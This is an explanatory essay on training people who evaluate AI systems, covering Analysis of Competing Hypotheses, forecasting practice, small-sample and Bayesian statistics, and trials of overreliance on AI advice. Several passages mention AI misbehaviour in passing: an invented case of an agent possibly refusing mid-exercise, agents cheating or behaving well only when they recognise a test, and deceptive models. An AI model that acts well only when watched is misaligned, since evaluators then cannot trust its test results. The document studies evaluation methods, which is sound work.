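Intelligence agencies rely more on structured techniques than on scored forecasts. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the United States made such techniques compulsory in intelligence work. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which is meant to reduce confirmation bias. An archived text, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

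An analyst first lists the possible explanations and the relevant evidence. She then draws a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates each pairing from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. She then adds up only the negative ratings in each column, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, she checks how far her conclusion depends on particular pieces of evidence and lists future findings that would change it.

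In this invented example, an AI agent stopped halfway through an exercise, and a transcript reader wants to know why:

| Evidence | The agent refused | A tool was broken |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returned an error just before the agent stopped | 0 | +2 |
| The same tool failed in two other runs that day | 0 | +2 |
| The agent had finished a similar exercise without objecting | −1 | 0 |
| The system log recorded the tool as working | 0 | −2 |
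| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** |

ACH ranks refusal first, although nothing in the matrix supports it and two findings strongly support a broken tool. Critics object that this way of ranking discards useful evidence and that the method doesn't define "consistent". If the reader had rated the system log −1 instead of −2, the two explanations would have tied. The matrix also has no place for base rates, such as how often tools break in this test.

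Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of ACH training before the task, and the other half received it afterwards. The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The most likely tribe had a calculated probability of 46%.

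| | ACH | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Its matrix seems to have drawn their attention away from the base rates, which the method leaves out. ACH also did not make their conclusions more consistent, though the researchers could assess consistency for only 16 people in the comparison group.

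The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm to accuracy. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, so the results show what happened after ordinary training, not what the method would achieve if people applied it exactly. The task also gave precise base rates, and the method was probably a poor fit because it has no step for using them.

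Karvetski and Mandel made the evidence more realistic by varying how reliable the sources were. Their 227 participants judged six cases, each with two possible explanations. People who used ACH did no better than the others on several tests of coherence, or whether their probabilities fit together logically. Dhami and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no analysis experience but not among experienced analysts.

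These results give little reason to expect ACH to improve verdicts. The matrix could still help a reviewer see which evidence an evaluator considered. An organisation that uses it for this purpose could add a row for base rates and tell evaluators to weigh evidence for an explanation as well as evidence against it.

### Forecasting the next test result

Many questions about AI safety lack the deadlines and clear answers that the Good Judgment Project's questions had. If an assessor gives a model a 95% chance of being safe and it causes no visible harm in its first year, she may have been right, she may have been overconfident and lucky, or the harm may not have happened yet.

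One remedy is to have evaluators forecast results that they will soon know. Before a test begins, each evaluator writes down a probability and a short reason without seeing anyone else's forecast, so that her score reflects her own judgement. When the result arrives, the organisation scores the forecasts and compares them with those of a simple rule, such as repeating the previous model's result. This would give evaluators quick feedback and gradually build the records needed for comparison classes.

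Success at this may not carry over to safety assessments. An evaluator could become very good at predicting benchmark scores by learning how much scores usually rise from one model to the next, which wouldn't help her recognise deception. In the calibration experiments, training didn't carry over reliably even between similar tasks. Practice on several kinds of question might help, as it seems to have in an early calibration experiment, but that too needs testing on AI evaluators.

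The choice of questions therefore matters. An evaluator could forecast whether an agent will cheat more often after testers remove the signs that it is being tested, whether a second team will get the same result with better prompts, or whether an independent reader who checks the files will confirm a suspected fault. These questions can be answered within days or weeks, and they concern the weaknesses in evidence that someone writing a safety assessment has to judge.

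Quick answers can also be wrong. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, an evaluator who predicted good behaviour will still score well. Organisations could include some questions that only later evidence from real use can settle, such as whether users will report a certain kind of failure within three months of release. This feedback would be slower and less complete, but it would come from the situation being assessed.

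An organisation could test whether forecasting practice helps evaluators find faults by randomly assigning some to make scored forecasts for three months and others to spend the same time reading transcripts. Both groups would then judge new cases, some sound and some with known faults.

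## Teaching statistics for small samples and correlated evidence

Evaluators can use standard statistical methods, rather than intuition, to decide what three successes in ten attempts show about an agent, to interpret a warning from an imperfect audit, and to combine ten reassuring tests that may share a flaw. The answers depend on assumptions, but once an evaluator states hers, anyone can check her conclusion. Researchers can therefore measure whether teaching brings people closer to the right answer.

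### What a few runs can show

Suppose an agent completes 20 runs without deleting any file it should have kept. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An agent that fails in 5% of runs would complete 20 runs without a failure 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the result is weak evidence against a 5% rate.

The tester can instead ask how high the failure rate could be before 20 clean runs became implausible. By convention, she looks for the rate p at which they would happen only 5% of the time:

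(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 14%, or one run in seven. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, 15%, and is easy to do in one's head. To bring the bound down to 1%, she would need about 300 runs without a failure.

When an agent sometimes succeeds, the tester needs a lower bound as well. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The Institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A month later, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

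The exact 95% interval for the first result runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The same calculation for six successes gives 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap a lot, but overlap is only a rough guide to whether two results differ. The tester should compare the two results directly.

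Fisher's exact test does this by assuming that the change of version made no difference. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 62,120 of those ways, the split between the versions is at least as uneven as three and six, so p = 62,120/167,960 ≈ 0.37. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

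A tester could misread that figure as a 37% chance that the versions are equally good, or as proof that the newer one did not improve. Ten attempts with each version are too few to tell whether it did. She would need about 50 with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

Shah reports that the newer version completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together with the first comparison, this is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the first comparison alone. The intervals account only for chance variation between repeated attempts at the same exercise. They don't account for the possibility that better prompts would have raised either score, or for how the model would do against a different network.

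### What a warning means when flaws are rare

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw. An audit flags 80% of the models with the flaw and 10% of those without it. An evaluator wants to know how likely a flagged model is to have the flaw.

She can work out by counting how likely a flagged model is to have the flaw. The audit flags 8 of the 10 flawed models and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so only 8 of the 107 flagged models, or 7.5%, have the flaw.

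Many people would give a much higher answer. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, describes how 100 doctors answered an almost identical problem about breast cancer screening. The correct answer was nearly 8%, but 95 of them gave a figure about ten times too high. One explanation is that people neglect the base rate. Another is that they confuse the chance of a warning if there is a flaw (80%) with the chance of a flaw if there is a warning (7.5%). Mandel thinks this confusion better explains the doctors' answers.

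The audit is still useful, because a flagged model is more than seven times as likely to have the flaw as one chosen at random, and only 2 of the 893 models that pass have it. If the evaluator audits the flagged models again, with the same error rates but independent errors, about 39% of those flagged twice will have the flaw.

Evaluators seldom know the base rate, so they should try several. If 100 models in 1,000 had the flaw, a single warning would mean a 47% chance that the model has it. An evaluator who can't choose between base rates of 1% and 10% can report the result for each, so that readers can see how much it depends on the unmeasured base rate.

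### Ten passes that may share a mistake

The 39% figure assumed that the second audit would not repeat the first one's mistakes. This is risky to assume, because Bowkis and colleagues argue that separate pieces of safety evidence often rest on the same assumptions. An invented example shows how much this matters.

An assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe. She runs ten tests. A safe system has a 90% chance of passing each test, and an unsafe one has a 45% chance. The system passes all ten.

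Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if unsafe ÷ chance of it if safe)

The starting odds that the system is unsafe are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Each pass multiplies them by 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. If the tests are independent, ten passes divide the odds by 1,024, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,000.

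Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones. For example, every test might contain a clue that it is a test. If the flaw exists, the ten passes are no evidence of safety. The multiplier for all ten passes becomes 0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.101, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 2.5%, roughly 100 times the first answer.

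| Tests passed | Chance unsafe, independent tests | Chance unsafe, 10% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

The last column never falls below 2.4%, however many more tests of this kind the system passes. After five passes, the assessor would do better to look for the flaw than to run more of these tests. If she could halve the chance that it exists, from 10% to 5%, the risk after ten passes would fall by about half, to 1.3%.

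The 10% is a guess, and another assessor might choose 2% or 30%. But an assessor who multiplies the ten results together as if they were independent is also guessing, because this assumes that the chance of a common flaw is zero.

### Teaching the law of large numbers

The first problem involves the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is more likely to resemble the population it came from. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether people could learn to use this rule in a 25-minute session. They randomly assigned 347 adults and high-school students, in small groups, to one of five conditions.

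One group read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. A second group read three worked examples that applied the rule to everyday events, and a third did both. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and a fifth had no teaching.

Everyone then answered 18 problems in writing, 15 of which called for the rule. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man, who has played them for years, is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer points out that the old man has the larger sample. One coder, who did not know which teaching each person had received, marked whether the answers used statistical ideas and whether they used them well.

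| Teaching | Answers that used statistical ideas | Share of those that used them well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Rule and demonstration | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all answers that were good statistical ones, which doubled from about 23% without teaching to about 46% with both kinds of teaching. The one-sentence definition made almost no difference, so the trained groups did not improve merely by realising that the experimenters wanted to hear about sample size.

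The worked examples all concerned things that people can measure objectively, but they helped just as much with problems about lotteries and subjective matters, such as which college a student would like better. A second experiment with 166 undergraduates varied the subject of the examples, and again the training helped no more with problems like the examples than with other problems. Fong and colleagues conclude that people already have a rough, general version of the rule, which teaching can improve directly.

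That is much better transfer than the bias courses achieved, but the test was also easier. People took it straight after the lesson, with a reminder that the rule might help. Fong and colleagues think the immediate test almost certainly contributed to the broad transfer, and that narrower subjects might have shown less transfer. They also chose problems that some untrained people could already answer statistically. A short lesson might do little for a problem that almost nobody approaches correctly, and the common flaw in the ten safety tests may be such a problem.

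### Knowing when sample size is not the problem

People who have just learned to distrust small samples might start to distrust every sample. Fong and colleagues checked for this with seven questions where objecting to the sample size would be a mistake. In one, a brewery tests 300 cases of new bottles after its mechanics have carefully serviced the filling machine, and finds that the bottles rarely jam. The sample is large enough, but the test is flawed because the machine was running unusually well.

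On four of the questions, false alarms were either very rare or about equally common with and without training. On the other three, about 16% of trained people and 10% of untrained people wrongly objected to the sample size. This training did less harm than the seminar that led medical students to report diagnoses that did not exist. False-alarm rates were higher in the second experiment for both trained and untrained people.

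An evaluator could make the brewery's mistake with a benchmark of 5,000 questions if the answers had leaked into the model's training data. If she had been taught only about sample size, she would be satisfied with the result, so a course should also include large samples that are misleading for reasons unrelated to their size.

Sampling problems also let trainers easily produce practice cases with known answers, which are rare in AI evaluation. A trainer could run two versions of an agent 500 times each on a short task, show a trainee ten runs of each, and ask whether the second version is better. From the full set of runs, the trainee can then learn almost immediately, and with near certainty, whether she was right. Some pairs should have equal success rates, so that trainees also learn when to say that they can't tell.

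### A statistics course and a telephone call

Fong and colleagues also tested whether people use statistics without a reminder. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, a randomly chosen half in the first week of term and the rest in the last week. The caller claimed to be surveying opinions about sport, and none of the students voiced any suspicion.

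One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that a player wins the award after an exceptional year, which probably included some luck, so his next year is likely to be closer to his usual standard. In the first week, 16% of the students gave this kind of answer, compared with 37% in the last week. Evaluators see the same effect when they try 20 prompts on a small test and keep the best one. Its score will usually fall when they test it again.

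The share of statistical answers to a second question, about why very high batting averages never last a whole season, rose from 50% to 70%. The course had no effect on answers to the other two questions, one of which asked students to criticise a study with a large sample. At the end of the course, most students still attributed the rookie's decline to something like laziness.

This is better evidence of transfer than the laboratory sessions provide, because the students had no reason to connect the call with their course. But the study had no comparison group outside the course, so other things they learned that term may have helped. The last calls also came while the course was still running, so it is unclear how much the students would remember a year later.

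Longer study may help more than a short course. Fong and colleagues asked people with different amounts of statistical education why a businesswoman is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where she has had an excellent meal. Almost none of the students without a college statistics course mentioned chance, compared with about 80% of a group of research scientists, nearly all of whom had doctorates. The scientists also differed from the students in many other ways, including ability and years of research. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found large effects of graduate training in psychology and medicine. An organisation that needs evaluators soon might therefore do better to hire people with this background than to give others a short course.

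### Counts in place of percentages

The audit problem became easier when it used numbers of models instead of percentages. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. These counts keep the base rate visible, because the 8 flawed models and 99 sound ones come from groups of very different sizes. They also replace a formula with one addition and one division.

Stating these problems in counts instead of percentages helps, but most people still get them wrong. A meta-analysis found that 24% of people solved them with counts, compared with 4% with percentages. One reason more people don't succeed is that some convert the counts back into percentages before they start. Kaplan and Du found no effect of the format when they tried to repeat the result in a statistics class. Reporting results as counts will therefore help some readers, but others will need to learn how to use them.

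*Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) compared two ways of teaching this skill in a single session. Some people learned to put the numbers into Bayes' rule, and others learned to turn percentages into counts and arrange them in a grid or a tree diagram. Mandel reports that both groups improved a great deal on the day. The last test came five weeks after the session in two experiments and three months after it in another. People who had learned to use counts still did as well as on the first day, while those who had learned the formula had usually lost much of their improvement. In an experiment that paid people bonuses, however, both groups kept up their performance equally well.

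Few of the bias courses had effects that lasted so well. A diagram may be easier to rebuild from memory than a formula, because a person who has forgotten the steps can start again by imagining 1,000 cases. The skill may also transfer to harder problems. After medical students learned to use counts on problems with one test and two possible outcomes, they correctly answered 81% of problems that combined two tests and 40% of problems where a test could have three results.

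All of these problems give people the numbers they need. An evaluator must first notice that a base rate matters and then find one, which may be the harder part. The short forecasting course taught people to look for base rates in similar past cases, so the two kinds of lesson could work well together.

### Intelligence analysts learn to draw trees

Mandel tried the tree diagram with 43 trainee analysts at the Canadian Forces School for Military Intelligence. They solved eight problems, took a brief tutorial and solved eight more of matched difficulty. In each problem, a person belonged to one of two groups, and the analysts learned whether the person had a characteristic and how common that characteristic was in each group. They estimated the probability that the person belonged to each group and then chose a group.

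The two probabilities should add up to 100%. The average total rose from 91% before the tutorial to 99% afterwards. Mandel set aside three analysts who had mostly answered "50%" before the tutorial. Among the rest, the share whose totals were right on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%, and the share who always chose the group they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83%. An evaluator who contradicts her own probabilities, as almost half of these analysts did at least once before the tutorial, may recommend a release that her estimates don't support.

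Mandel found no significant link between the level of a trainee's course and the accuracy of the estimates, so senior staff may need the lesson too. The tutorial helped most where the errors had been largest, and did not simply raise every estimate.

The results are weaker evidence than they look, because there was no comparison group and the second test followed immediately. The tutorial had also told the analysts that the two probabilities must add up to 100%, a rule they could follow while getting both wrong. Their estimates moved closer to the correct values, but the two groups were always the same size, so ignoring the base rate didn't make an estimate less accurate. The trial therefore can't show whether the lesson would help with a problem like the audit, where the answer depends mostly on the base rate.

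Some Canadian intelligence courses have since adopted the tutorial. Mandel acknowledges that Bayes' rule has limited use in intelligence work for now, because few assessments rest on numerical evidence. AI evaluators have more of it, including success rates and the error rates of their detection tools, at least for tests with known answers.

Neither Mandel nor Fong and colleagues taught people to allow for mistakes that several tests share. A tree diagram could show this possibility as an extra branch. Of 10,000 imagined assessments, 8,000 would be of safe systems and 2,000 of unsafe ones, and in 200 of those 2,000 the tests would share a flaw. About 2,789 of the safe systems would pass all ten tests. So would about 70 of the 200 unsafe systems whose tests shared the flaw, but on average fewer than one of the other 1,800. Teachers would still have to find out whether trainees add the extra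 branch without being told that the tests might share a flaw.

### Statistical guidance and software for AI evaluations

Organisations can also give evaluators software that does the calculations. The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* page lists HiBayES, a framework that the Institute published in May 2025 for analysing test results with hierarchical Bayesian models. These models suit evaluations in which an agent attempts many exercises only a few times each.

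A hierarchical model treats the exercises as related. It estimates how much success rates vary between them and uses this to set how far each exercise's result is pulled towards the average. Suppose that the average success rate is 30%, and that the exercises are alike enough for this average to count as much as ten extra runs of each one. An agent that fails all five attempts at an exercise then gets an estimated success rate of 3 in 15, or 20%, instead of the raw score of zero. If it succeeds in all five, the estimate is 8 in 15, or 53%. The model also gives a range of plausible values around each estimate. The adjustment can mislead if one exercise is unlike the others, because the model will pull a correct result towards an irrelevant average.

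The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (2025) applies related models to autograders, AI systems that score other AI systems' outputs. Some studies suggest that autograders favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family. The Institute's method predicts each score from a weighted sum of factors, such as which model produced the answer and whether a person or an AI system graded it. An analyst can then estimate how much of a high score is due to the grader's biases and how much to the answer. The method works for pass-or-fail results, ratings on a scale and counts of mistakes, and the Institute has published the code with worked examples.

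The Institute's article explains how to use the models but doesn't report whether evaluators who use them reach better conclusions. A correct interval helps only if the reader interprets it correctly, and the doctors' answers to the screening problem show that trained professionals can badly misread a probability. A study could test whether intervals help by showing some evaluators raw scores and others the same scores with intervals, then asking all of them which of two systems is better. Their answers could be checked against the results of many more runs of both systems.

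Assessors would still need to understand the third problem even with better software. A hierarchical model can account for similarities that the analyst specifies, such as several exercises that use the same tools. It can't detect a flaw that affects every test, because the data contain no unaffected test for comparison. If an assessor enters the ten passes as independent results, the software will do the arithmetic correctly and return a 0.024% chance that the system is unsafe, even if the passes are not independent.

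## Experiments with people who judge AI outputs

A search of computer-science preprints found no trial that randomly assigned AI evaluators to training in heuristics and biases. Such a trial may exist in medical or psychological journals, which the search did not cover.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sets out a plan for 400 people each to judge one written debate between AI systems. Some debates contain an anchor, heavy jargon, a fallacy that the judge may overlook, or a very long argument. The researchers predicted that judges would favour the side helped by these features. Because the experiment measures biases without training judges to resist them, it can show which biases matter in this work, but not whether training would protect judges from them.

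Most remedies for overreliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong) change the task or the interface. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts them into two main groups. Some push people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is, for example by displaying its certainty. Evaluators could learn to do both, but researchers have mostly built the help into the interface, so evaluators lose it when they switch tools.

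### Practice with immediate feedback

Practice with feedback has the most direct support. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers each saw 17 pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, but a person had written one and OpenAI's GPT-4o the other. Participants guessed which passage the person had written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A randomly assigned group saw the right answer after every pair, while the others learned only their total score at the end.

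People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4 to 67.8), compared with 55.4% (52.0 to 58.7) for those without it and 50% for guessing. Only the feedback group improved as it went along. Each further pair multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, so ten more pairs would raise a 58% chance of being right to about 70%. The 65.1% includes the early pairs, before people had learned much, so it probably understates their accuracy by the end.

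Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and they did worse than chance when they gave the highest confidence rating. Feedback largely removed this problem. After adjustment for other factors, higher confidence went with lower accuracy in the group without feedback. In the feedback group it went with higher accuracy, though that link was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore better evidence that feedback reduced misplaced confidence than that it taught people to tell when they were right.

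Participants found the AI's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but at the start they tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Several people in the group without feedback held this belief firmly and were wrong repeatedly without suspecting it. Participants who frequently used AI did no better than those who seldom used it, so ordinary experience had not corrected the mistake. Raters who never see corrected ratings can also keep making mistakes without noticing.

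The feedback screen showed both passages with their true labels, so people learned about the texts as well as their own record. This may explain why they became more accurate, whereas volunteers in the early calibration experiments mainly learned to adjust their stated confidence.

Labelled examples may help even before practice begins. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study by Clark and colleagues that tested three brief lessons on telling human from AI text. One listed useful and misleading cues, another gave labelled examples with explanations, and the third compared a labelled pair of texts. Evaluators did somewhat better after each lesson, but only the one that gave labelled examples with explanations had a significant effect.

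The Czech trial took place in a single session and tested people on the same model they had practised on, so it can't show whether they would have kept the skill for a month or recognised the writing of GPT-4o's successors. Recognising who wrote a passage is also a narrower task than judging whether it is true or safe.

### Teaching people how AI systems work

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users what AI systems can and can't do, and correcting their misconceptions. For example, people may not realise that a model's explanation of its answer can misdescribe how the model reached it. The paper also suggests giving users plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people.

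Such teaching can raise people's scores on an AI literacy scale without making them better judges. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model scored 55.22, compared with 51.44 in a control group. The largest difference was in data literacy. Detecting AI and recognising its attempts to persuade are the parts of the scale closest to an evaluator's work, and the differences there were small and could be due to chance.

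The best-known trial in this area, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

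Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

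These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did not lower accuracy in those three cases, the doctors given flawed advice made the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the remaining cases. They were free to ignore the advice. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

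Both groups had taken the AI-literacy course, so the trial shows that a weakness remained after training but doesn't measure the training's effect. Without the course, the doctors might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only people with AI training.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the errors misled doctors. The control group had correct advice on all six cases, which probably helped them, so some of the gap may exist because the other doctors lacked that help. Only a group with no AI advice could have separated this effect from the effect of being misled.

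Researchers could measure the effect of the course by giving it to a random half of the doctors before the test and to the rest afterwards, as in the British trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Everyone would still get the training, and the test could stay as it is. The cases should include sound advice as well as flawed advice, to check whether the training makes doctors too quick to reject sound advice.

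Knowledge of the subject may protect people slightly against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors still reached the wrong answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the crowd workers. The groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' advantage seems to have been in resisting bad advice. However, the study compared existing groups rather than randomly assigned ones.

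### A traffic light beside the advice

A follow-up trial tested a way to help AI-trained doctors at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors judged six cases with optional advice from a newer ChatGPT. For every doctor, the advice contained errors in three of the cases. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a reliability rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of three assessments by language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

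The light is a tool, not training, and the trial did not test whether doctors judged better after it was removed. The trial also tested both cues together, so its results can't show whether the general accuracy figure would have helped without the light.

The light works only if the other models detect the mistake. The three models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they had no part in making the planted errors. Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of Claude Sonnet and Gemini overlapped more (a correlation of 0.60) than those of a model and a group of people (0.41). If several models make the same mistake, the light may turn green for a wrong answer and make the evaluator more willing to accept it.

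### Higher accuracy without better judgement

People can become more accurate just by following a good adviser more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of displaying advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With one display, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice.

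Weighting these figures by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of 62% for the first display and 67% for the second. The second figure is higher only because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right a quarter of the time, the same behaviour would have given 50% and 46%. According to the paper, the displays changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad.

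Citations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When a doctor had been wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor resisted the model's answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

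Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations might not account for the whole change. Still, doctors seem to have treated a citation as a reason to agree. For most medical questions, agreeing was likely to be right, and the gain of nearly 12 points could help many patients. The same habit is riskier for an evaluator, whose job is to find wrong answers.

### Arguments for both answers

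Showing people the case for each side can turn the advice to consider the opposite into a procedure. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 online workers. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. A random half first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer.

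Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by copying its answer every time. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reading the arguments seemed to make people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. This is promising for oversight, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. People who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer overall, and there was no clear sign that they held back more when it was wrong than when it was right. They may have become more sceptical of the model without getting better at telling when it was wrong. Even so, their accuracy on the questions the model got right did not measurably fall.

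People who had read the arguments were better at catching errors but had worse Brier scores, at 0.376 compared with 0.329 for people who had not read them. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments trusted the model with more confidence, and the model was usually right.

Participants still got the question right in 72 of the 192 conversations in which the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers read all 72 and found that in 20, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it said, or both. The rest were mostly luck or slips. Evaluators could practise spotting contradictions, though this skill would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

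Everyone in the experiment had received written tips on questioning the model. The tips were to ask for particular facts before asking for the answer, to present each option separately as true or false, and to request detailed reasoning. They came from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. No group went without the tips, so the experiment can't show whether they helped, but people who had them still did not score higher than the model's own 75%.

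Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the 2022 study and found a simpler explanation for its success. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Those who did well may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't, which works only as long as people know things that the model does not.

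### Twenty minutes of research

The second study in *Confirmation bias* gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. A randomly assigned group also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority. For a Lojban translation, the list might suggest checking the exact meaning of the word that differed between the two options.

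The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to guide a non-expert towards the answer, so many participants probably spent their 20 minutes on unhelpful suggestions. A list written by someone who knew the subject might have worked better, just as a list of possible diagnoses helped doctors more than questions about bias did.

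Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. That is plausible, but it would also be reasonable for someone who trusts a mostly reliable source to become somewhat more confident after finding supporting evidence. Participants' confidence also rose less when the answer was wrong, so their research did help them somewhat to tell wrong answers from right ones. A clearer test of confirmation bias would be to give the same sources to people who had not seen the AI's answer.

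Ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may move both weak and strong evaluators towards the AI's own level. This is uncertain because the group was small and not randomly assigned.

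If the pattern holds, an organisation could lose its best evaluators' advantage by showing them the AI's verdict too early. The organisation could also study how these evaluators work. Recchia and colleagues had screen recordings of people's research and used the top two performers' methods to train a language model, but the model did not improve. They did not try teaching those methods to other people.

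### Paying people to be right

Half of the participants in the first study knew they would earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5, imitating the way they had questioned it, did at least ten percentage points better on similar questions. Knowing this had no detectable effect on their accuracy, and nobody earned the bonus. Participants couldn't see the result that the bonus depended on and could hardly predict it, so a simpler scheme might have worked better.

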